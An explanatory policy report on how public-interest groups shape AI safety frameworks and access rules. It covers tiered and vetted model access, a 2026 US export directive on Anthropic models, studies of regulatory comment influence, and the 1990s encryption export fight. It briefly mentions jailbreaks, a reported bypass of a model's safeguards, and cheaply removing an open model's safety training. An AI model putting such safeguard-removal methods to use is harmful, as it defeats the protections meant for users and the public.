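# Civil liberties and public-interest input into AI safety frameworks, and its effect on who may use powerful systems

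## Who may use powerful AI systems, and who tries to influence that

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned on 1 July.

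An access regime is the set of rules and practices that determine who may use, study or obtain a technology, and on what conditions. Much of the access regime for frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability at the time, comes from safety frameworks. These are laws, official codes and company policies that set which AI risks a developer must assess and what it must do in response to the results. They mainly address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, but they also affect, often as a side effect, whether a student or a small security firm can use a given model.

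Civil society organisations, non-profit bodies independent of government and business, have tried to shape rules of this kind since the disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. They send comments to agencies, give evidence, negotiate with companies and go to court. This counts as public-interest input when people do it on behalf of the public rather than a company or agency.

### Rules about the model and rules about the user

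A developer worried about misuse can change what the model does or who gets to use it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of a language model whose developer does not want it used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which makes the model bad at diagnosis for every user. Or it could leave the model unchanged, vet users and refuse access to anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Shevlane calls changing the training data a software-level use control and vetting users a procedural one.

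Structured access is his name for a way of releasing AI that relies on both. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a controlled interface, without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it. This matters because anyone with a full copy can retrain the model to remove its built-in limits. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. The company approved users, monitored what they did, and sorted uses into those it allowed, banned, or would judge case by case.

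Anthropic's two June models show how rules about a model's behaviour and rules about who may use it depend on each other. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described them as two versions of one system. Fable has safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos went only to vetted cybersecurity and infrastructure partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same split for the 5.1 versions in September. So the limits on Fable's behaviour made wide access acceptable to Anthropic. Doubts about those limits can also lead to restrictions on access. As Anthropic understood it, the June order, which restricted use by nationality, was based on a report that somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards.

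Shevlane acknowledges that structured access gives developers a great deal of power. He suggests that governments or independent civil society bodies could instead set standards for which capabilities go to whom. He also distinguishes two meanings of "democratising" AI, which are letting many people use it and letting users collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. Publishing a model achieves wide use but makes collective control harder, since nobody can then enforce common terms. Public-interest groups differ over which of the two they want.

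### From open weights to no release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and described a tension across them between concentrating power and mitigating risk. The levels describe how a developer releases a model. By 2026, companies and governments were also sorting prospective users by age, employer, purpose and nationality. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

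Open weights give the widest access. The developer publishes the model's trained numerical parameters, and anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer makes this decision once and cannot refuse individual users afterward. People still need the computers and skill to run the model, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap between release and practical access in detail. The developer also cannot take the model back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), it gives up monitoring, rate limits, safety updates and the power to revoke access. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

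General availability means that the developer runs the model itself and serves anyone who accepts its terms. The developer decides who has access and can ban users. A user whom Anthropic has banned can log in and submit an appeal form, which the company's own Safeguards team reviews. Anthropic's grounds for a ban include opening an account from an unsupported location, so even a generally available model is not available everywhere.

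Some companies check users' identity or age, either voluntarily or to meet a legal duty. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users who want certain capabilities may have to show a physical, government-issued photo ID and take a live selfie. Persona, an outside firm, collects and holds the images. Photocopies, student cards and digital driving licences do not count, and users under 18 can be banned. Users who fail can try again several times and then submit a contact form. These options can help someone whose photo was blurry, but they do little for someone who has no accepted ID.

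Vetted access, which companies often call trusted access, limits use to people or organisations that have passed a check of identity, purpose or trustworthiness. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work is a developed example. At its standard level, models keep their ordinary safeguards. For applicants approved for Daybreak Blue, several of the same models refuse fewer security requests. Daybreak Red extends this to the newest models and adds specialised ones, but OpenAI offers it only to approved businesses, not individuals. Because refusals in this programme depend on the user's level of approval, the rules about refusals also determine who can use the models for certain security work.

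An applicant whom OpenAI rejects for Daybreak has little recourse. The verification page may offer another attempt. If it does not, OpenAI says that support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The terms were stricter in August 2026, when OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals. On paper, a user whom Anthropic bans for breaking its rules has more recourse than a security researcher whom OpenAI rejects without explanation. In some regions, nobody can apply for Daybreak.

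Licensing by nationality shifts the decision about who may use a system to the state. An export control requires a government licence to send a technology abroad or release it to foreign nationals. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The June order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence, and users have no part in that exchange. The U.S. Code also exempts export-control functions, with limited exceptions, from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments and must respond to the significant ones. The same provision removes the usual route to judicial review.

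A customer who loses access can still sue on other grounds. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the US government in federal court on 23 June. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Few individual users could afford such a lawsuit.

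Access is narrower still when only the government may use a model. In early June 2026, a US executive order provided for a voluntary preview in which the government would see certain new models before any other outsider. The threshold for which models qualify is classified. Hurel, writing for RUSI, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are set out in published law. Because the US threshold is secret, outsiders who have to wait for a model during the preview cannot check whether the government applied it correctly.

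The most restrictive option is for the developer to release nothing. OpenAI partly did this in 2019, when it initially shared only the smaller versions of its GPT-2 language model. A developer that withholds a model entirely makes the decision alone, and outsiders have no refusal to appeal and may not know the model exists.

### Where a safety framework becomes an access rule

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies share a fairly consistent structure. They set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would pose a severe risk. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, is giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Companies then test how close a model is to a threshold, typically before deployment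 and sometimes during training and after deployment. A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards against theft of its weights and against misuse once it is deployed. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back.

All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, but they are less uniform in the parts that would cost a company most. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Some of these measures have since become public rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers.

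The safeguards in safety frameworks can affect who may use a model. METR defines deployment safeguards as covering both the model and access to it, so a company whose model crosses a threshold may train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use it, or do both. The requirement to secure weights against unauthorised access also rules out publishing them above the relevant threshold, even if the policy never mentions open weights.

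Toh and Jain, who write for the SAFE AI Foundation, argue that existing frameworks and regulations specify what developers must do as capability rises but contain little about who downstream may have that capability. They propose three tiers of access. Systems for learning would stay open, even to anonymous users. Systems for research and development would have registration and identity requirements that tighten as capability grows. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, and every use would be recorded. They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, to run the scheme.

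The complaint seems mostly right as a description of the texts. In practice, somebody at the company supplies the missing part, often outside the framework. OpenAI sets out its conditions for Daybreak in help-centre articles, which it rewrote between August and November 2026. An outside group that studied only the company's safety framework would miss those conditions.

Outsiders also face a problem of timing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and places deployment decisions under evaluation. By then the organisation has already decided, during planning, how much risk it will accept and which stakeholders it will involve. A group that first hears of a model at its release is therefore arguing about how to apply criteria that others chose. General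 risk standards call for communication and consultation throughout the process, but the paper leaves that subject out to keep its scope manageable.

### Interests that pull apart

People who object to an access rule are usually defending one of a few interests. Free expression and the right to receive information are the oldest in this field. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s and helped establish in court that code is speech. It now argues that free expression requires access to tools such as language models.

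Due process concerns whether a decision comes with notice, reasons, and a chance to contest it. Commerce did not publish its June order or its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warned that private directives to single companies leave the public uninformed about the threat.

Equal treatment is harder to see from outside, because a programme can look open and still exclude people. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten schemes that give academics access to frontier AI or to computing for it, and found that half admitted only certain types of institution. She also followed her own award of a 25-seat research workspace. Her university required staff to clear even free AI tools with its technology office, and 18 days after her request she had received only an automated ticket. One case cannot show how common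 such delays are, but a university with an established approval process could plausibly use the same award at once.

Preventing misuse is the reason companies and governments give for most restrictions, and it often conflicts with privacy and anonymity. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that it keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could study and block jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Keeping data longer improves the company's chance of finding attacks it missed. But a lawyer or journalist who wants no record of a conversation must accept the retention or do without the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had real downsides with customers. Shevlane had suggested in 2022 that developers could monitor use in ways that preserve privacy, which would reduce this conflict but not entirely remove it.

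### The groups and their disagreements

Digital rights groups such as EFF focus on free expression and privacy, and generally want the public to have powerful tools without needing permission. Civil rights organisations such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights are more concerned with discrimination. They tend to look at how police forces, employers and landlords use AI, and may want to restrict those users while widening access for others. Consumer and child safety groups such as Common Sense Media focus on harm to the person using the product. Digital rights lawyers may worry that age checks, which these groups see as protecting children, would end anonymous use.

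AI safety advocates hold a wide range of views. Toh and Jain would leave modest systems open to all and keep frontier weights off the internet. Others, such as the campaign group PauseAI, want the development of more powerful systems to stop, so the question of who may use them would hardly arise. Free-market organisations distrust the state to control access. The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, asked after the June order whether the government now had a "kill-switch" for American AI labs. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argued from a libertarian position that a promise not to require approval before release means little if officials can impose severe restrictions afterwards.

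That order drew criticism from nearly every side, but for different reasons. EFF objected that the public was losing a tool it had a right to use. R Street objected to the government's power over companies. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, criticized officials for using the "least answerable instrument" they had. A published licensing scheme with stated reasons and a right of appeal would address much of the Transformer objection but none of EFF's.

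## How outside groups influence rules, and how to test whether they did

A group that objects to an access rule can try to change it by commenting on a draft, joining the body that writes the rule, publishing an open letter, lobbying legislators, suing, demanding government documents or asking for a citizens' panel. These methods differ mostly in what officials must do in response. An agency must obey a court order, for example, but has no legal duty to respond to an open letter.

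### From being informed to sharing the decision

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US federal urban programmes, set out the usual scale for such differences in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the bottom two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to win people over or pacify them. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can learn about a plan, comment on it and perhaps get a few seats on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, people can bargain with officials or outvote them. Most attempts to involve the public in AI sit at informing and consulting, according to Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) in *Between Niti and Nyaya*.

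Outside groups can use freedom-of-information requests to seek records that may show who met whom and how a draft changed. Officials owe them only the documents, and sometimes do not supply even those. In CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* (2026), which reports a survey of civil society organisations, an Argentine consultant describes a government that never answered requests about its AI security unit.

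Notice and comment is consultation with some legal force. The agency must respond to comments, but it does not have to change the rule because of them. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges can strike down the final rule if the agency arbitrarily disregarded the record. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, lists guidance documents among the exceptions to notice and comment in its *Draft Statement of Principles Public Participation* (2023), and agencies can also skip the procedure for "good cause". An agency that only requests information does not have to reply to the comments it receives. The White House made such a request for its 2025 AI Action Plan and received over 8,700 comments, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025).

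A seat on a drafting committee or standards body can give a group more influence than submitting a comment, because members argue over the wording before anyone has publicly committed to it. Many technical standards are voluntary, but a government can make one binding by writing it into law. How much influence a seat gives depends on the votes. A lone non-profit among thirty company engineers can be outvoted, which is roughly what Arnstein called placation, while a group whose consent the committee needs is a partner. Small groups may also struggle to afford the travel and staff time. An organisation working in Nigeria told CIVICUS that companies often dominate AI policy discussions even when civil society is invited.

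The organisers of a citizens' panel choose members of the public, usually by lot, and give them evidence and time to deliberate. The panel's place on the ladder depends on what the sponsor promised beforehand. If the sponsor can set aside the recommendations without explanation, the panel counts as consultation, however well its members deliberated.

Outside groups can put pressure on an agency by lobbying legislators, who can rewrite the statute it applies or question its officials until they reconsider. Public-interest groups seem to have done fairly well at this. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), when policy historians credit interest groups with a significant policy change, they often name advocacy groups, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. This may be because business influence is harder to see. Libgober and Carpenter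 (2024), in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, found that many of the most powerful advocates before US financial regulators can describe their work as lawyering, which exempts it from lobbying disclosure.

Lawsuits have no obvious place on Arnstein's ladder. Unlike a commenter, a court can annul a rule or order the agency to redo it. But a group that sues must show that the rule harms it or its members, and it can usually challenge only the rule's legality. An agency that loses because it gave poor reasons may issue the same rule again with better ones. A group may also have no grounds to sue. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that binds an agency from a right that a person can invoke, and an agency may have a duty to notify people about its use of AI even though those people have no right to enforce it.

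### What happens to comments

Political scientists have studied notice and comment closely because it leaves a draft, comment letters and a final text to compare. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of commenters.

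Money probably helps explain which groups influence rules. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy* (Carpenter et al., 2022) covers over 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, and identifies over 6,000 organisations among the commenters. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, to have their concerns addressed.

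Large numbers of supporters do not appear to make up for a lack of money. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation supplies a text and its supporters send it in. The campaigns concerned 22 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in or after 2012 and finished by January 2017. The EPA responded to the vast majority of the campaigns, but its final rules showed little consistency with their requests. Most campaigns state a preference in a few sentences and offer little legal or technical information, so the agency can set them aside with little legal risk. In *Where's the Spam?*, the same team found that industry campaigns tend to have more substance than those of environmental groups.

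Campaigns may still change what agencies discuss. In his work on public pressure, Judge-Lord found that agencies were more likely to add a passage on environmental justice when commenters raised the subject, or when the agency received many comments on any subject. Advocates might count that as a success, though a passage in a rule's preamble does not require anyone to act differently.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, is more encouraging for commenters. It collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match them with passages in the rules. Agencies took wording for the final text directly from 10.8% of the comments matched to a provision they modified and 26% of those matched to a provision they added. These percentages cover only comments already matched to a changed or new provision, so the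 rate for all comments must be far lower. Human reviewers who checked a sample of the models' labels agreed with 80% of those for direct uptake. The overall rates also don't show whether businesses supplied most of the wording, so they do not contradict Yackee and Yackee.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied single requirements, such as a deadline or an emissions threshold, instead of whole rules. They matched 70,075 comments to the requirements in 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022. The EPA revised 69.0% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5% of the rest. When requirements were compared within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with no effect. The overall gap may arise because contentious rules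 attract more comments and also change more. Most of the revisions concerned requirements that no commenter had addressed.

### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing a draft with the comments and the final text can show that somebody asked for a change and that the text later changed that way. If the wording is distinctive, it can also suggest where the agency found its language. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the request caused the change. In 2015 the head of the EPA told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported the agency's proposed rule on protected waters, and the final rule matched the majority view. But those commenters supported what the EPA had already proposed, so the match is no evidence that they changed the rule, though they may have helped it survive. Balla and colleagues, who recount the episode, decline to draw causal conclusions from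 their own data.

Outside groups sometimes influence rules before there is a draft to compare. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, argues that interest groups often shape proposals while officials are still gathering information, and sometimes keep an issue off the agenda. If a company persuades an agency to propose nothing, researchers have no text to study.

Other people also press for changes between the draft and final rule. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups. The White House also reviews major rules, and outsiders can ask to meet the reviewers. *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger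 regulation, reports that 65% of participants in these meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public-interest groups. Rules discussed in meetings were 29% more likely to change, though lobbyists presumably ask for meetings about the rules they think they can change.

An agency's own account of its reasons is limited evidence of who influenced a rule. Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text (summarised by Fan and Yao, and by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). According to Love, agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. A citation therefore shows that officials addressed a comment, but they may have rejected it.

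### Participation inside companies and across countries

Companies that develop AI also involve outsiders, but they seldom publish drafts, so researchers have far less to compare. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 governmental, intergovernmental, civil society and multi-stakeholder organisations. The documents recommend involving affected people to rebalance decision power, understand the setting in which a system will work, anticipate risks, build trust and allow public scrutiny. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies involved people mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. A firm can therefore report extensive stakeholder involvement when it has mostly asked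 customers what they want. These results may not describe the few companies that build frontier models, because the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 practitioners through a paid survey platform and the rest through their own online networks.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compares countries on 38 indicators, five of which concern civil society. Four cover what civil society organisations do themselves on inclusion, ethics, labour and safety. The fifth covers the government's mechanisms for including them in AI policy and governance. Researchers collect the evidence through a global survey and convert it into a score. Measuring the groups' work separately from the government's mechanisms is useful because a country can have many active groups and a government that never includes them in policymaking. But a national score cannot show whether a particular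 request changed a rule.

### A four-step test of influence

To claim that public-interest input changed who may use a technology, one needs evidence of four things:

1. The group made a specific request.
2. The text then changed in the way it had asked.
3. Evidence traces the change to that request and not to something else.
4. Different people could then use the technology.

Suppose an agency drafts a rule that lets only staff of accredited universities use AI models that design proteins. A non-profit for independent biologists asks the agency to also admit anyone a recognised scientific society will vouch for. The final rule includes this exception, and within a year 300 biologists without university posts are using the models.

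The non-profit's dated letter in the public file shows when it asked for the exception, and comparing the draft with the final rule shows that the agency added it. A journalist then obtains the agency's meeting records and finds that a company that sells such models had asked for the same exception two months before the non-profit wrote, and had given the agency an estimate of its lost sales. The agency's explanation of the final rule repeats the company's reasoning and mentions the non-profit only in a list of commenters.

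The claim fails at the third step. The letter may have helped, and it might have been enough if the company had stayed silent, but the record contains no evidence for either. The non-profit's influence is therefore unproven, which is a weaker conclusion than saying it had none. The fourth step still holds because 300 more people gained access, regardless of who was responsible.

Better evidence could still support the claim, such as proof that the company opposed the exception, or internal emails showing that officials reopened the question the day after the letter arrived. The case for influence would also be stronger if the non-profit had asked for something the company had no interest in, such as written reasons for every refusal, and the agency had adopted its wording. That smaller claim could pass the first three steps but fail the fourth, because rejected applicants would learn why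 they had been turned away without any change in who has access.

The test is strict and will miss some real influence. If a group persuades officials to drop a harsher rule before they publish anything, there will be no change in the text to find. If two groups succeed only by working together, each may fail the third step.

### Whether outsiders should have a say

Much of the case for participation is that outside groups can tell drafters things they do not know. The officials in the invented example, for instance, might not have known how many biologists work outside universities. Some evidence suggests that civil society brings information that companies do not. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments in 40 US dockets related to AI. In comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and about 3.4 times as many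 research articles. However, a count of citations does not measure accuracy, and a company may know things about its own model that no article contains. The study also did not test whether agencies wrote better rules as a result of the comments.

Another argument is that people have more reason to accept a restriction if they had a chance to contest it. But officials can hold a consultation to make a settled decision look open, as on the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation. Gaikwad and colleagues call a similar risk "legitimacy before protection", in which a government may win trust by publishing plans and inventories before anyone can use them to challenge a decision. So this argument is strongest when officials have to give reasons and could still change course.

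Participation may also protect against capture, in which regulated companies get a regulator to serve their interests. If other groups put their evidence on the record, officials cannot so easily treat the companies' account as the only one. Yet companies can use the same channels with more staff and money, and some scholars worry that they will overwhelm agencies with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in AI comments. But public comment does little to offset the large advantages they note industry has in lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

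The most practical objection to public input is delay. An agency needs weeks to collect comments and often months to answer them, and by then a developer may have released a new model. Goodwin (2026) argues in *A People-centered, Power-conscious Regulatory Democracy Balancing Distributive Justice and Delivery Efficacy* that deliberately engaging stakeholders produces better rules and produces them faster. He is writing about climate policy, where officials have time to plan. In an emergency lasting days, a more convincing answer is to issue a rule with an expiry date and take comments while it is in force.

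Critics also question whom these groups represent, since nobody elected them and few have time to comment on AI. Only 17% of the organisations in the CIVICUS survey try to influence how companies and governments develop, deploy or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and the main obstacles include a lack of money and expertise. This is a good reason not to treat comments as votes, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because a group can be right about a flaw in a rule without representing anyone. Groups can also answer this criticism by working together. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said that agencies change rules in response to comments especially when these come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

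Secrecy is harder to overcome. An agency cannot publish a working method for defeating a model's safeguards to invite comments on it, and a company has good reason to keep some test results on biological weapons private. Outsiders can still discuss who should be eligible, how long a restriction should last and where a rejected user can appeal without knowing the dangerous details. A government could also give a few independent reviewers security clearance to check whether the secret evidence supports the restriction. These reviewers could not tell the public what they had seen, so everyone else would have to trust their judgment.

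## Encryption export controls, 1991–2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s the US government classed almost all encryption as a munition, and anyone exporting it needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on licence applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys and allowed some stronger software to go to financial institutions and to subsidiaries of US firms. Exporters could not ask a court to review the decision that a product was a munition.

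No law limited the encryption that Americans used at home. But software companies said it was impractical to make separate products for the domestic and export markets, so the export limit also tended to weaken what Americans could buy. Most foreign customers got products with short keys or looked for non-American ones. Cryptographers risked prosecution if they disclosed encryption software to a foreigner without a licence, even at a conference in the United States.

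### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies spread abroad over the Internet, and federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. They dropped it in 1996 without charging him. By then people in many countries had strong encryption, although the government had not changed the export rule to allow it.

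In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise in which Americans would get a strong cipher but police with legal authority could still read what it protected. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes the device at the centre of the plan, the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Before two chips could communicate, each had to send a block of data containing the key for that conversation, encrypted with a second key held by the government. Officials who intercepted the call could use the second key to recover the first and decrypt the conversation.

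In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use Clipper's encryption without giving the government a usable key. The receiving chip checked the block of data meant to carry the key against a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. Blaze had tested a related card for email and stored data, and AT&T argued that Clipper telephones were different because their users could not access the block.

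His finding let users keep the strong cipher and shut out the police, which removed the government's reason for offering the cipher. It did not help strangers read anyone's messages. The federal standards agency NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and that private use was voluntary. Few people bought the chip, but the administration kept the underlying idea and turned to "key recovery", in which a third party holds a spare key to the user's data.

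### Expert advice and the move to the Commerce Department

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the whole policy. Critics of encryption controls were often told they would change their minds if they saw the secret evidence. Scientists had attacked the report of a 1981 study group because the group accepted the government's national security claims without obtaining the clearances needed to check them. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) recounts that members of the council's 1996 committee did receive clearances and still called for a change of policy.

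The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended that the government promote widespread use of cryptography. John Gilmore, a co-founder of EFF, posted the recommendations to a mailing list on 30 May, the day the report was released. According to the text he posted, *NRC Cryptography Report* (Gilmore, 1996), the committee opposed any ban on encryption within the United States, wanted policy to develop through open public discussion, and said that the government should progressively relax export controls but not eliminate them. The committee also wanted the government to do more about criminals who used encryption, for instance through new penalties, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996). Its position was much more moderate than EFF's.

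In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996) let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building or marketing products with key recovery. They had to show progress every six months to renew this permission. The rule also stated that the government could restrict encryption even when foreigners could buy a comparable product elsewhere, and that courts could not examine that question.

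The council got a partial relaxation of the export controls, tied to a key-recovery scheme that privacy groups opposed. The Commerce Department also continued to let anyone export a printed book of encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, while requiring a licence to send the same code on a disk.

### How long a short key lasts

A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. In July 1998 EFF demonstrated a machine that could try every key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher the government had adopted in 1977. The machine had about 1,500 custom chips working in parallel and cost less than $250,000. It won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours, testing an average of 88.8 billion keys a second.

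At about 90 billion keys a second, EFF's machine would need about 12 seconds to try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. It would need about nine days to try all the 56-bit keys, because there are 65,536 times as many. On average, a search finds the key after trying half the possibilities, but in the contest EFF found it after trying a quarter.

| Key length | Time to try every key at 90 billion a second | Where the length was used |
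|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds | Usual export limit before the end of 1996 |
| 56 bits | 9.3 days | DES |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years | Limit for mass-market products freed from licensing in 2000 |
| 80 bits | About 426,000 years | Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | About 10<sup>20</sup> years | PGP |

These times shrink as hardware improves. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, EFF later combined its machine with nearly 100,000 personal computers and broke DES in 22 hours and 15 minutes. But no plausible increase in speed would have let this method break a 128-bit key.

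The numbers mattered because officials had told Congress something quite different. At a House hearing in June 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message. Crowell answered that a message encrypted with a 64-bit key would take 7,000 years. In 1998 a Justice Department official told senators that breaking one 56-bit message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI had no such resources.

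Crowell may have been right about a Cray, but a Cray is a general-purpose machine, and a serious code-breaker would build special chips. For $3 million, a code-breaker could buy about twelve of EFF's machines. EFF expected speed to rise roughly in line with spending, so twelve machines could try every 64-bit key in about six and a half months, if chips for a 64-bit cipher ran as fast as EFF's.

EFF said that the government had used such claims to justify both weak encryption and key recovery. EFF's machine weakened both arguments. If a small non-profit could read DES messages, so could a criminal gang or a foreign company, which meant that users needed longer keys. Cheap code-breaking also made it harder for the FBI to say that it was helpless without key recovery. EFF published the full design so that others could check it, but only in a printed book, because putting it online might have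 been a crime.

Later in 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products to most of the world without promising key recovery. It also allowed longer keys for several favoured groups, including insurers, health organisations and, with restrictions, online merchants. The changes were a real retreat on key recovery, but they gave many foreign users easier access to DES, a 56-bit cipher that EFF had already broken and urged people to stop relying on.

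### What the courts held about source code

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence for the source code, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper, though they dropped the claim about the paper after he sued. EFF sponsored his case. Bernstein submitted statements from Zimmermann and others to show that they had faced similar difficulties. A federal district judge ruled against the State Department's rules in 1996 and the Commerce Department's in 1997, but put the second order on hold while the government appealed.

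On 6 May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld that ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression under the First Amendment. It reasoned that cryptographers write code to convey ideas precisely, much as mathematicians write equations. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that it required official permission before publication.

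Such a system can survive only with strict safeguards, which the judges found this one lacked. Officials could refuse a licence on the vague ground that an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit stopped applying once they referred an application to the President. A rejected applicant could not go to court. The majority stressed that its holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

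The dissenting judge in Bernstein's case saw source code mainly as a tool. He wrote that most people who export it want to help others keep messages secret, and that few recipients care about the ideas in it. He accepted that Bernstein might still win a narrower claim about his own academic work. The majority replied that expression does not lose its protection just because it has some direct use. The dissent has a point about most users, but it does not really explain why Bernstein should have needed a licence to discuss his research.

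The Ninth Circuit withdrew the majority opinion on 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel, so the opinion does not bind any court. In January 2000 the court sent the case back to the original three judges to consider new export rules. The following month the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein in writing that he could post his code.

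Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case with the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). He wanted to put encryption programs on his course website and, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to his class. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code but would need a licence to send an electronic version containing controlled software. A district judge rejected his challenge in 1998, calling source code inherently functional.

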